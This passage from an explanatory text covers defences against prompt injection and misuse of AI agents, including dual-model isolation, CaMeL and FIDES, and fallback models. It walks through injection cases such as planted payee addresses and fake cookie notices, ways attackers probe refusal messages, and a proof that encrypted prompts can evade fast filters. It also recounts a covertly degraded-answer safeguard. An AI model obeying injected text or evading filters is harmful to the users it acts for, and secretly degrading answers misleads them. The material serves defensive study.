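Parsing also can't stop an attacker who supplies a false value in the right format. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay Doctor John, and the agent looks up the doctor's email address. An attacker has planted text in the record that lists the attacker's address as John's. The address is in the correct format and the agent calls only the tools it should, but the money goes to the attacker.

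### How isolation works

The software developer Willison (2023) proposed the two-model pattern that most later systems build on in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A privileged model takes the user's request and has access to tools, while a quarantined model without tools reads untrusted content. A controller made of ordinary software passes material between them.

In a system of this kind, the shop owner's request would go through these steps:

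1. The acting model reads the request and asks for the supplier's latest email.
2. The controller fetches the email and stores it as VAR1. It tells the acting model the name VAR1 but not the contents.
3. The acting model asks for the delivery date in VAR1.
4. The quarantined model reads the email and returns "Thursday". The controller checks that this is a date and stores it as VAR2.
5. The acting model asks for a calendar entry on VAR2, and the controller fills in the date.

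The acting model works throughout with references to text it does not read. The type check in step 4 is more typical of later systems. In Willison's version, the quarantined model may return any text, such as a summary, but the acting model must not read it unless it is a choice from a fixed list of categories, because the controller can verify that the answer is on the list.

Willison called the solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the acting model would undo the protection.

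Some newer systems deliberately let text through. *ORBIT* (2026) describes a version in which the quarantined model writes a summary and the acting model reads it. This breaks Willison's rule, because an injection that affects the quarantined model can be repeated in the summary. *Twin Agent* (2026) limits the risk by passing on only short hints and checking each one with an injection detector. This relies on attackers rarely finding a short injection that both evades the detector and works on the acting model. These designs may well work better than an ordinary gate, but like a gate they depend on recognising attacks.

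Even under strict isolation, an attacker can manipulate the values that the quarantined model returns. The model could return the attacker's address instead of Doctor John's, and the acting model would pass on the reference without detecting the change. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes an injected email that gets the quarantined model to quote the user's notes in a reply. Because the plan already included sending a reply, the notes are sent with it.

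### CaMeL and FIDES: checking where values came from

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) adds rules about where a value may go. The acting model turns the user's request into a short program (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*). A special interpreter runs the program and tracks the source of each value. If the program takes Bob's address from an email, the interpreter marks the address as untrusted. A rule can then require the user's approval before the agent sends anything to it.

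Someone has to write these rules and keep them up to date. Users who get too many approval requests tend to start approving them without reading them.

Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, plans one step at a time instead of writing the whole program first. It labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. If a tool result would make the acting model's context less trusted, FIDES hides the result and gives the model a reference to it. The model can still read trusted parts of the same result, such as the date of a bank transaction when only its description is suspect.

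FIDES can also restrict the quarantined model's answer to a fixed type, such as yes or no. It includes the type in the label, because a yes or no can carry far less of an attacker's message than free text. A rule might then let the acting model see an untrusted yes or no but not untrusted free text.

Two outside teams have rerun CaMeL on AgentDojo. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran each of the 16 banking tasks three times. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a run on all 97 tasks. In the table, "isolation only" means the system had two models and references but didn't enforce its rules. The percentages for FIDES are averages over AgentDojo's four areas, weighted by the number of tasks in each.

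| System | Tasks | Task success, isolation only | Task success, rules enforced | Successful attacks, rules enforced | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL with GPT-5.2 | 16 banking | 67% | 37.5% | 0 of 231 | Garby and colleagues |
| CaMeL with MiMo-v2.5 | 16 banking | 71% | 37.5% | 0 of 357 | Garby and colleagues |
| CaMeL | All 97 | Not reported | 30% | 0 of 629 | *SecureClaw* |
| FIDES with GPT-4o | All 97 | 61% | 52% | 0 | Costa and colleagues |

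In the FIDES test, a GPT-4o agent with no defence completed about 82% of the tasks, but 152 attacks succeeded against it. When FIDES used isolation only, 21 attacks succeeded. When it enforced rules, none succeeded by the researchers' count. AgentDojo's automatic check counted three, but the researchers examined them by hand and judged that they were not real successes.

The CaMeL figures come from teams that built competing systems, and the run on all 97 tasks used an adapted version, so CaMeL's own developers might get better results. The banking figures are also imprecise because they cover only 16 tasks. Still, both teams found that with its rules enabled, CaMeL stopped every attack but left most tasks unfinished.

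Isolation stops many attacks even without the rules. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of 144 combinations of a banking task and an attack, the plan for the task contained no step that the attack could use. For example, an attacker can't steal money if the user has only asked for a summary of recent payments.

With the rules off, 4 of 382 attacks (about 1%) succeeded against CaMeL with MiMo-v2.5. Enforcing the rules reduced the number to zero but cut task success by 33 percentage points. If a successful attack does as much harm as 10,000 failed tasks, the rules are worth enforcing when at least about 0.3% of tasks are attacked. That threshold would be lower against an attacker who focused on supplying false values, because isolation alone would stop fewer of those attacks.

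Better models may complete some of the lost tasks. GPT-4o often confused the names of references or made unnecessary calls. Costa and colleagues found that, with the rules enforced, FIDES completed 41% of the travel tasks using GPT-4o and 68% using OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model of the time.

In May 2026, Microsoft announced the release of FIDES, previously only a research system, as part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents (*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026). The company has also built prototypes that apply the same kind of labels in its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot CLI.

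### When the content has to decide the next step

The shop owner's request is easy to isolate because the acting model can plan every step without access to the email's contents. Other requests can't be fully planned in advance. Suppose a user asks an agent to read three emails and set up a meeting if one of them requests it. The agent can't determine whether to open the calendar until the emails have been read.

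FIDES can handle this example by restricting the quarantined model's output to a fixed type. The quarantined model returns only yes or no to indicate whether there is a meeting request. The acting model reads the answer and, if it is yes, requests the meeting details as a reference and creates the event. An attacker can still cause a false meeting to be created, but can't use a yes or no to pass new instructions to the acting model. The quarantined model could also choose from a longer list of actions, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding the email.

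The researchers classify about 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as ones where the content determines the steps. The share is 5% for office work but over 40% for banking and Slack. The version of FIDES they tested didn't use fixed types, because most AgentDojo tasks don't need them, so the test didn't measure how many more of these 20 or so tasks FIDES could complete with fixed types.

A fixed list works only if someone can foresee the options. This is hard for an agent that operates a computer through its screen, because almost every click depends on what is showing. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the acting model writes a plan with a branch for every situation it can foresee, such as a cookie notice covering the page. A second model looks at the screen and answers questions that determine which branch the agent follows.

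These plans contained about 40 branches on average, compared with about 4 in CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, the design kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models that could see the screen. An attacker could still use a fake cookie notice in an advertisement to steer the agent into a branch that the acting model had written for real notices, and so to the attacker's website. Rules like CaMeL's are little help here, because the same click might close a notice or delete a file.

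When the user wants the agent to do whatever a text says, even a long list of options fails. One of AgentDojo's banking tasks is to read a file and follow its instructions. In the reruns by Garby and colleagues, CaMeL's acting model wrote a program that could carry out any instruction in the file with the matching tool. The model never read the file, but its program gave whoever wrote the file control of the tools. Attackers got through this way when CaMeL's rules were off, but with the rules on, CaMeL would have to refuse the user's request too.

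Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, that allows exceptions. Before reading anything untrusted, the agent can specify in its plan that it will trust a particular piece of content for a particular purpose. This raised task success from 62.5% to 75% with one model and from 54% to 65% with another. Attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 attacked runs.

Both were runs of the same task. The user asks the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker has replaced the bill with a false one. The agent did what the user asked. Labels can show that the file is untrusted, but the genuine bill would carry the same label. To stop the payment without blocking genuine bills, someone or something has to judge whether the bill is real, or the user has to approve the payment.

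## What to do with an input that has been flagged

Suppose a security engineer asks a model whether an attacker could exploit a flaw in a compiled program, and a gate flags the request. The engineer may work for the program's owner or be planning a break-in, and it's unclear from the request which is true. How the system responds will affect both kinds of people. A developer has five main options.

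| Response | Cost to a legitimate user | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The whole answer | That this wording failed, and perhaps why |
| Ask the user to rephrase | A minute or so, if the user can tell what caused the flag | The same, with an invitation to try again |
| Send the request to a fallback model | The difference in quality between the two models' answers | That the gate fired, if the system shows the switch, and whatever the fallback model answers |
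| Send it to a person | A wait and some privacy | Little until the reviewer decides |
| Allow it for verified users | An application and a wait for approval | Nothing about the gate, but a stolen verified account becomes valuable |

An attacker learns from any refusal that they need to change something and try again, and a more informative refusal helps attackers as well as honest users. When a check on Claude Fable blocks a request sent through the API, Anthropic returns an ordinary response with the stop reason "refusal", usually with a category such as cybersecurity or biology. Honest developers need the category to decide what to do next, but an attacker can use it to work out which part of the request caused the block.

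Anthropic tries to discourage this kind of probing by charging for some refusals. When it blocks a request before any output, it still charges if the category is biology, AI development or extraction of the model's reasoning, but not if it is cybersecurity. Anthropic chose the three charged categories because they produce few false alarms. The charge is probably a weak deterrent for short prompts. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, 10,000 refused requests of 400 tokens each cost $40. The charge matters more to an attacker who has to send a long agent session with each attempt.

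Asking the user to reword an input works best when the user knows what was wrong with it. Anthropic tells Fable users that editing an earlier message often helps, but its checks also cover files, search results and memory. A user who was blocked because of a sentence on page 40 of an uploaded report may not know what to edit.

### Extending the cost rule to a fallback model

Refusing a legitimate request costs its full value $V$. With a fallback model, the user loses only $D$, the difference in value between the two models' answers. But the hostile requests now reach a second model, which mishandles them with chance $m_f$ and causes a loss of $L_f$ each time. Rerouting is better than letting the first model answer when

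$$p \cdot m \cdot L > p \cdot m_f \cdot L_f + (1-p) \cdot D$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p > \frac{D}{D + mL - m_f L_f}$$

provided that $mL$ is larger than $m_f L_f$. If it isn't, the fallback model does at least as much expected harm as the first, and rerouting only makes the answers worse.

Take the earlier example of $V = 1$, $L = 10{,}000$ and $m = 2\%$, where refusal was justified above a cut-off of about 0.5%. Suppose the fallback model's answers are worth 80% as much, so $D = 0.2$. It falls for 5% of hostile requests, but it is less capable, so each success does only a tenth of the damage. Then $m_f L_f$ is 50, and the cut-off is

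$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 200 - 50} \approx 0.13\%$$

The developer can now justify flagging requests that are only about a quarter as likely to be hostile.

At the other end, some requests are too dangerous even for the fallback model. Refusing becomes better than rerouting when the expected harm from the fallback model outweighs the value of its answers to legitimate users:

$$p > \frac{V - D}{V - D + m_f L_f} = \frac{0.8}{50.8} \approx 1.6\%$$

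In this example, the first model should answer when the chance of hostility is below 0.13%, the fallback model should answer between 0.13% and 1.6%, and neither should answer above that. A classifier that gives a score can support this with two thresholds. A developer who sends every flagged request to the fallback model assumes either that none of them is above 1.6% or that the fallback model will refuse those that are.

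### How Claude Fable's fallback works

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with a fallback to Claude Opus 4.8, and argued that an answer from Opus is far better for users than a refusal. Anthropic also reported that more than 95% of sessions had no fallback, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed essentially as well as Mythos 5, the less restricted version of the same model.

Besides cybersecurity and biology, the checks cover a narrow set of AI-development tasks and distillation (extracting a model's abilities to train a competing one). At launch, Opus 4.8 handled flagged requests in every area with a visible fallback, but Opus 5 now handles those in biology and AI development. Anthropic recommends no fallback model for requests to reveal the model's reasoning, so those requests remain refused.

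In Anthropic's apps, a conversation that is switched to Opus after a flagged message stays there until the user changes back, and Anthropic warns that the same text may then set off the check again. One false alarm early in a long project can therefore leave the user without Fable's help for everything that follows, so $D$ should count all of those later answers. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a block pauses the conversation and they choose whether to edit the message or send it to another model.

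Developers using the API get no fallback unless they set one up. They can let Anthropic choose the fallback model for each category or list up to three models, which the system tries in order. Only a block by a safety classifier triggers the fallback. If the fallback model is overloaded, the developer gets the original refusal, so a service with too little capacity reserved on Opus will refuse people at its busiest times. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* says that Fable 5.1 refuses materially more often than earlier Claude models, and advises customers to treat refusals as a normal response and plan for them.

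The system can also block Fable partway through an answer. If the developer shows the answer as the model writes it, the user keeps Fable's partial text and the fallback model continues from there. If the developer waits for the complete answer, the system discards the partial text and the fallback model starts again. Discarding the text is safer when it may already contain something useful to an attacker.

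The first cybersecurity check on Fable 5.1 is a probe, according to Anthropic, so Fable processes at least part of a request before the request can be blocked. The fallback mainly keeps Fable's answer from the user.

For cybersecurity, it seems to do this well when nobody is trying to evade it. The classifiers fired consistently across all of Anthropic's tests of cyber capability, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. Anthropic concludes that Fable gives an attacker no more help with these tasks than Opus 4.8 would. $L_f$ is then the harm attackers could do with Opus 4.8, which they could use directly anyway.

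### Attacks that succeeded on the fallback model

The argument is different for prompt injection. If an agent reads a hostile web page and the system hands the task to an older model, that model may have the same tools and be easier to fool. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the technology blogger paddo (2026) argues that the fallback is the weakest part of Fable 5.1, and claims in the article's summary that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests ran on the fallback model.

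Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 supports the claim for two of five tests. In all five, the attacker planted instructions in content that the agent read during a task. The table shows the results without Anthropic's prompt injection probes, which scan tool outputs for such instructions.

| Test | Share handled by a fallback model | Successes on a fallback model | Successes on Fable 5.1 itself |
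|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's fixed set of attacks | 23% | 1 | 4 |
| Gray Swan's trained attacker, coding | 95% | All | 0 of 369 |
| A stronger version of that attacker, coding | About 64% | All | 0 of 2,826 |
| Trained attacker, operating a computer through its screen | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Browser use | 16% | 21 | 8 |

The body of paddo's article is more careful than its summary and notes that the fallback did no harm on the fixed set. But it wrongly attributes the 21 of 29 successes to computer use instead of browser use.

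The weaker claim, that the fallback made Fable 5.1 easier to attack, holds up well in three of the tests. In coding, the stronger attacker succeeded in 57% of all attempts, which works out to nearly nine in ten of those that Opus 4.8 handled. In the browser test, Opus 4.8 took over in about 11% of 1,100 attempts, and 20 of those attacks succeeded, or roughly 17%. The success rate against Fable itself was about 0.9%.

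Some of this gap may come from the tests. Gray Swan trained its coding attacker on earlier Claude models, and Anthropic developed the browser attacks against Opus 4.7, a close relative of Opus 4.8. Both sets of attacks may therefore work unusually well against the fallback model. The attempts that triggered a switch may also have contained the more effective attacks. On the fixed set, where neither explanation applies so clearly, the two success rates were almost identical.

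Still, the browser figures are bad enough to change the decision. If a successful attack causes a loss of 10,000 whichever model it fools, the expected loss from a hostile page is about 90 with Fable and 1,700 with Opus 4.8. Since $m_f L_f$ is far larger than $mL$, no value of $p$ justifies the switch. The cyber classifier is meant to stop users from getting dangerous help, and switching to a less capable model is a reasonable way to do that. But when the text that triggers it is an attack on the user, the agent needs a model that is harder to fool, or one with fewer tools.

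Anthropic's other safeguards make up for much of this. The injection probes cut the stronger coding attacker's success rate from 57% to 13%. In the browser test, adding both the probes and a check on the agent's actions reduced the number of successful attacks from 29 to zero. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

The fallback has a smaller effect on how the whole system behaves with users. In Anthropic's automated behaviour tests, Fable 5.1 with fallbacks was slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused. Those answers are probably less useful to someone with bad intentions, since they come from weaker models.

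### The dispute over hidden safeguards

At launch, Fable 5 also restricted help with building frontier language models, but without telling the user. According to the original system card passage quoted in Willison (2026), Fable would still answer such requests itself, but Anthropic would reduce the quality of the answer by altering the prompt, steering the model's internal activations or making small changes to its weights. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

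Anthropic was worried about speeding up AI development, especially by helping other companies build systems as risky as its own without comparable safeguards. Its terms already forbade using Claude to develop competing models. It argued that enforcing that rule through safeguards would avoid helping the developers most willing to break it.

That is a reason for the restriction, but it doesn't directly explain the secrecy. Rivals who saw a block would know to reword the request or use a different model, but they might not realise that a mediocre answer was deliberate, and this is probably why the restriction is hidden. Secretly giving a worse answer reveals less to an attacker than any other way of handling a flagged request, at least until someone compares the answers with another model's.

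Secretly weakening the answer also does the most harm to a legitimate user. A user who sees a refusal can look for help elsewhere, but one who gets a deliberately weakened answer may build on it for weeks and blame their own method when the results are poor. The loss from a false alarm can then be much larger than $V$, which covers only the missing answer. False alarms are also harder for the developer to find, because users can't report blocks they don't know about.

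Critics objected within hours of the launch. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, collected their responses:

- Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, was appalled at losing access to leading models "in an under the table fashion" and called Anthropic anti-science.
- Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, said the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that companies use AI safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.
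- Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while weakening it for everyone else, which would increase its power.
- Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led work on an AI scientist at Anthropic, feared that the limits would slow research on diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's.

These objections are partly about secrecy and partly about the restriction itself. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, accepted that Anthropic was entitled to its visible cyber and biology filters, though they could be frustrating, but described the hidden safeguard as the damaging part.

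Anthropic quickly apologised for the secrecy, telling reporters "We made the wrong tradeoff", and said it would make the safeguards visible. By 11 June, two days after the launch, it had revised the system card to describe an ordinary fallback to an Opus model. The restriction remained, so the change did not address Howard's objection. Willison welcomed the change but thought dropping the category altogether would be much better.

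Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers, but didn't explain how this was connected to making the safeguard visible. Perhaps a visible safeguard has to catch more borderline requests because rivals can now see which wordings it blocks. By September, Anthropic listed AI development among the categories with few false alarms and charged customers for refusals there. Going by its own measurements, being open about the safeguard seems to have added few false alarms, though it has published no before-and-after figures.

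### What rerouting did to benchmark results

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how outside testers dealt with a related problem they faced in June. When a tester runs an exam on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 answers some of the questions, the score measures a combination of the two models. In Anthropic's coding tool, testers had to search separate log entries to find out which model had answered. Through the programming interface, they could either count refusals as failures or let Opus retry the questions.

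Using Opus's answers instead of counting refusals as failures barely changed Fable 5's overall score from the testing company Vals AI (75.14% versus 74.92%). But on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, it moved Fable from 94th place to second. A buyer who looked only at the overall score would miss that the model was almost unusable for biology at the time.

Another company, Artificial Analysis, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its index. Fable 5 still came first with Opus's answers included in its score. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% when Fable worked alone and 17.6% when Opus took over all or part of the work. This doesn't prove that switching lowered the pass rate by five percentage points, because the two groups contained different tasks. Opus 4.8 passed 15.8% when it took the test by itself.

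The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to test Fable 5 because of a different safeguard. Anthropic keeps all traffic to models of this class for 30 days so that it can investigate attacks and false alarms, and the foundation didn't want to hand over its secret questions.

Anthropic has since measured some of the performance lost to its safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 technical tasks in fields such as physics simulation and computer-aided design, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. According to paddo, Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where an earlier, less precise version of its cyber safeguards intervened, even though the test isn't about cybersecurity. The standard error on each score is about two points, so chance could account for part of the difference.

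Testing tools have begun to let testers score a flagged task either by a fallback model's answer or as a failure. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, added a setting to its tool Inspect that lets testers name fallback models for a run. Testers should publish the score with fallback answers, the score with refusals counted as failures, and the share of tasks flagged. The first score reflects what users of Anthropic's apps will get, and the second is closer to what developers will get if they don't set up a fallback.

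### Sending flagged messages to a more careful model or a person

A fallback model doesn't have to be weaker. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. Reasoning models spend longer on a problem before they answer, and OpenAI expected them to give more helpful responses in these cases. If they do, then apart from the delay, $D$ is zero or negative for a false alarm, so the developer can set a very low threshold.

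Users don't always agree that the second model is better. Later that month, some ChatGPT users complained that the system was switching them from GPT-4o, whose style they preferred, without clearly telling them. OpenAI replied that it switched models message by message and that ChatGPT would say which one was active if asked. Anthropic's notice and label are a better solution because users don't have to suspect a switch to find out about it.

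Some flagged messages need human review. OpenAI's parental controls, also from September 2025, include a check for signs that a teenager may be thinking of self-harm. A small team of trained people reviews the flagged cases and can alert the parents if there are signs of acute distress. Unlike a fallback model, the reviewers can consider the whole situation and act outside the chat. There is also little reason to hide the gate in these cases, because the user is usually someone who needs help, not an attacker.

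The drawbacks of human review are delay, lost privacy and added work. A person in crisis can't wait hours for a reply, so the model still has to answer well in the meantime. A false alarm lets a stranger read a private conversation, and a mistaken alert could make a teenager less willing to confide in anyone. If each flagged exchange takes five minutes to read, a gate that flags 595 per million, as in the earlier example, creates about 50 hours of reading per million exchanges. Human review is therefore practical for rare and serious categories, but not for a gate with Fable's launch settings in biology.

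### Access for verified users

Of the five responses, only verification gives the developer better information about who is asking. The engineer with the compiled program gets the full model's answer if the developer has already confirmed what the engineer does and for whom.

Anthropic began by lifting safeguards for a small group. At Fable 5's launch, existing partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders of critical software, could use Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic also planned to give selected biology researchers a version with the cyber safeguards but without the biology and chemistry ones. Lifting only the safeguards that interfere with a person's work is sensible, because a biologist's credentials don't show that they have permission to break into a network.

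By September, the biology programme had enrolled its first participants, who according to paddo were all from US organisations. The cyber programme still relaxed safeguards only on Opus models, with Mythos 5.1 to follow. Since November, organisations in both fields have been able to apply for Mythos 5.2.

The burden falls on people who can't prove who they are, such as independent researchers, students or small firms abroad, who may have legitimate work but no institution to vouch for it. Approval may also help less than people expect. paddo mentions someone who claimed to be in the cyber programme and still found Fable unusable for writing rules to detect attacks. That is a single anonymous comment, but it gives applicants a reason to ask which model and safeguards the approval covers.

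Verification also makes an approved account worth stealing, and an approved organisation may have a dishonest employee. The developer should therefore keep monitoring verified users and be able to withdraw their access.

A company can also get some of the benefit without direct access to the less restricted model. Claude Security, which Anthropic offers to all its enterprise customers, uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a customer's code for flaws and suggest repairs for a person to review. The customer receives the findings but can't give Mythos other instructions through the product. This would help the engineer if the employer has the program's source code, but not if it has only the compiled version.

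## Harmful inputs that get through because they are worded differently

Suppose the hotel trains a classifier to keep cancellation requests from reaching its chat assistant. In the training examples, most cancellation requests came through a web form that puts the booking number first, while most ordinary questions came through the chat window. Because a booking number usually indicates a cancellation in these examples, the classifier learns to give it a high weight. It may then give a low score to a guest's chat message saying "Please give our room to someone else" and a high score to a request for a cot that includes a booking number.

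Training picks up whichever features separate the two groups of examples. Some of these features belong to the meaning, but others belong to the vocabulary, tone, layout or source. Someone who rewords a message can keep the meaning and change everything else, and the score will move to the extent that the classifier relied on everything else. (A word list relies on nothing but the vocabulary.)

Guests vary their wording without trying to get past the gate. They write in different languages, and some take three paragraphs to reach the point. Overall traffic can also change, for example if the hotel starts taking bookings from tour companies whose messages look nothing like the training examples. Some people do choose their words to get past a gate. Hotels rarely have this problem, but anyone who runs a gate against malware requests should expect it.

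### Ordinary rewording

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) measured how ordinary rewording affects six open guard models, which are classifiers that judge whether a text is safe. They had a language model reword a set of answers and discarded any rewording that changed the meaning. Depending on the guard model, 36% to 75% of the answers it had confidently rated unsafe had at least one rewording that it rated safe. Fewer than 1% of the answers confidently rated safe had a rewording that was rated unsafe.

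An answer counted as flipped if any of its rewordings changed the label, so these rates overstate the effect of a single rewording. If each of ten rewordings had a 7% chance of flipping the label, the answer would count as flipped about half the time. Round figures such as 60.00% and 75.00% also suggest that few answers were confidently unsafe to begin with. The rates are only indirect evidence about a gate that reads prompts, because the reworded texts were answers.

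They then trained the guard models to give all the rewordings of an answer the same score. When they used the average score as the target, the models became more consistent partly by rating everything as safer, and their accuracy on a separate safety test fell. A target close to most of the scores, leaning slightly towards "unsafe" in doubtful cases, worked better. The average flip rate fell from 45% to 25% for the larger Llama Guard model and from 35% to 7% for the smaller ShieldGemma model. Accuracy rose by one to three percentage points in five of the six models.

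The results were worse on styles absent from the training, such as legal language and pirate talk. Llama Guard's flips among the confidently unsafe answers fell from 58% to 37%, but its flips among the confidently safe answers rose from 6% to 10%. For Granite Guardian, another of the models, the latter rose from 19% to 27%. Some of the reduction in misses may therefore have come with more false alarms. Pinneri and Louizos didn't hold the false-alarm rate fixed, so it's hard to say how much.

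Even a text's format can affect whether a detector catches a harmful input. For *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assembled 38,675 pairs of web pages, most of them built around prompt injections found on real websites. The two pages in a pair differ only in whether the injection is present, so a detector can't succeed by learning which topics or layouts attackers prefer. The researchers gave detectors each test page as HTML (the page's code), as Markdown (plain text with simple formatting marks) and as an accessibility tree (the outline that browsers provide for screen readers), and checked that the injection survived in every format. The table compares a small detector they trained on such pairs with GPT-6 Astra, which they simply asked to judge the pages. The miss rates follow from the accuracy and false-alarm rates they report.

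| Format | Trained detector: misses | Trained detector: false alarms | GPT-6 Astra: misses | GPT-6 Astra: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | 2.0% | 1.4% | 3.5% | 14.3% |
| Markdown | 6.2% | 7.4% | 3.3% | 15.1% |
| Accessibility tree | 8.1% | 5.8% | 3.9% | 13.8% |

The trained detector missed three to four times as many injections when the same pages arrived in a format other than HTML. It also raised more false alarms, so the threshold alone doesn't explain the loss. Astra's results hardly changed, although its false-alarm rate is too high for most products. A developer who changes how an agent reads web pages should retest the gate, even if the agent visits the same sites.

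### Traffic that differs from the test data

Developers usually test a classifier on examples that they held back from training, but these come from the same sources as the training examples. If the hotel held back a tenth of its messages, the booking numbers would work just as well on those, and the test wouldn't reveal the problem.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much testing probes on the same collections they were trained on can overstate their performance. The study trained probes to separate harmless prompts from those containing jailbreaks, injections or harmful requests, using about 105,000 prompts from 18 public collections. On held-back prompts from the same collections, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.997. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt.) Fomin then left one whole collection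 out of training at a time and tested on it. The AUC fell to 0.912, so the probe scored a harmless prompt above an attack about 9% of the time instead of 0.3%.

The likely reason is the same as for the hotel's classifier. Six of the collections contained only attacks and five contained only harmless prompts, so a probe could classify those prompts correctly just by recognising which collection they came from. A separate classifier identified a prompt's collection with 96.6% accuracy. Fomin tried several standard remedies, including giving some examples more weight and balancing the classes, but none closed the gap.

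Among six collections with their own official test sets, leaving the collection out of training lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point for one and 25 points for another. A developer therefore can't predict how a gate will do on new traffic by subtracting a fixed amount from a published result. AUC also averages over all thresholds, while most gates operate at a false-alarm rate of 1% or less, where the loss may be larger or smaller.

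Some of the same caution applies to the trained detector in *BrowseSafe++*, because its test pages came from the same collection as its training pages. The paired pages do remove one kind of shortcut the detector could use.

### Rewording meant to mislead

*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports a harder test, in which harmful requests are reworded to look harmless and harmless ones to look harmful. The typical model in the study refused 32% of the harmful requests and 4.5% of the harmless ones.

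The study compared these refusals with Latent Guard, a monitor that reads the model's internal activity. Latent Guard caught 23% of the harmful requests at the same false-alarm rate as the refusals. It did worse than the refusals in 13 of the 15 models and better in none.

These requests were chosen to be difficult, so the 32% figure can't be used to estimate how many harmful requests a model refuses in ordinary traffic. It may be closer to the rate for people who choose their words carefully, but it is probably too high for a determined attacker, who can see which wordings fail and try others. Detection rates have often dropped below the published figures when attackers adapted, and Fomin cites a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues that got past twelve recent defences this way. Published rates may also be too high because, as Hossain and colleagues mention in their review, researchers are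 more likely to publish defences that worked.

### What a fast filter can't guarantee

A developer can retrain a gate on every new wording that turns up. But Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some models this will never catch every harmful wording, if a certain cryptographic assumption is true.

According to the theorem, for any source of harmless prompts with enough variety, there is a model and a second source whose prompts make that model produce harmful answers. No filter that runs much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart.

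The assumption is that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can make quickly but that nobody can solve without a set amount of computing time. In the version used for the proof, the maker multiplies two large primes $p$ and $q$ to get $n$, and picks a random number $r$ and a large number $t$. The solution is

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

where "mod $n$" means the remainder after division by $n$. Anyone who knows only $n$, $r$ and $t$ has to square $r$ again and again, $t$ times in a row, and extra processors don't help. The maker knows $p$ and $q$, and can first replace the huge exponent $2^t$ by its remainder after division by $(p-1)(q-1)$.

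With $p = 3$, $q = 11$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$, the exponent is 1,024, and its remainder after division by 20 is 4. The maker only has to calculate $2^4 = 16$. Someone without the primes has to square ten times, taking the remainder after division by 33 each time, to get the same answer. With realistic numbers, the maker can make this difference in work as large as they like.

In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's solution as the key. Any program that writes varied prompts makes random choices, and the attacker replaces these with the puzzle and the encrypted request. The resulting prompt reads like an ordinary harmless one. The model recovers the puzzle and the encrypted request from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish the encrypted request from ordinary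 randomness.

A fast filter therefore flags nearly the same share of harmful and harmless prompts from that source. If it withholds 0.05% of the harmless ones, it catches only about 0.05% of the harmful ones. However much it is retrained, it would have to withhold about 90% of the harmless prompts to catch 90% of the harmful ones.

The theorem doesn't show that such prompts are common, or that they work on any model in use. Ball and colleagues concede that the model's behavior in their proof may be contrived, since it has to look for hidden puzzles and obey what it finds in them. But they argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real ones. They cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a platform for programs that handle cryptocurrency, in which a flaw once considered theoretical cost users over $60 million.

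The main theorem also doesn't apply to a check that has as much computing time as the model. Ball and colleagues prove stronger results for more hostile conditions. For instance, even a filter that has more computing time than the model can fail if the model shares a secret key with the attacker. Another result covers answers whose harm is very hard to determine. These results matter more to someone who suspects the model of working with the attacker than to a developer whose model is merely easy to fool.

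The researchers conclude that an AI system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgment, and that filters outside the model can't make it safe. This is well supported as a warning against promising that a small filter will catch everything, but as a general claim about filters it goes further than the proof, which only rules out a guarantee that covers every model. A filter can still stop most of the harmful requests that people actually send.

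The assumption is also unproved. A large enough quantum computer would break the squaring puzzle, and so would a fast way to do the squaring on ordinary computers. The proof would then need one of the time-lock puzzles that cryptographers have built on lattice problems, which they hope will resist quantum computers.

### A test for misses

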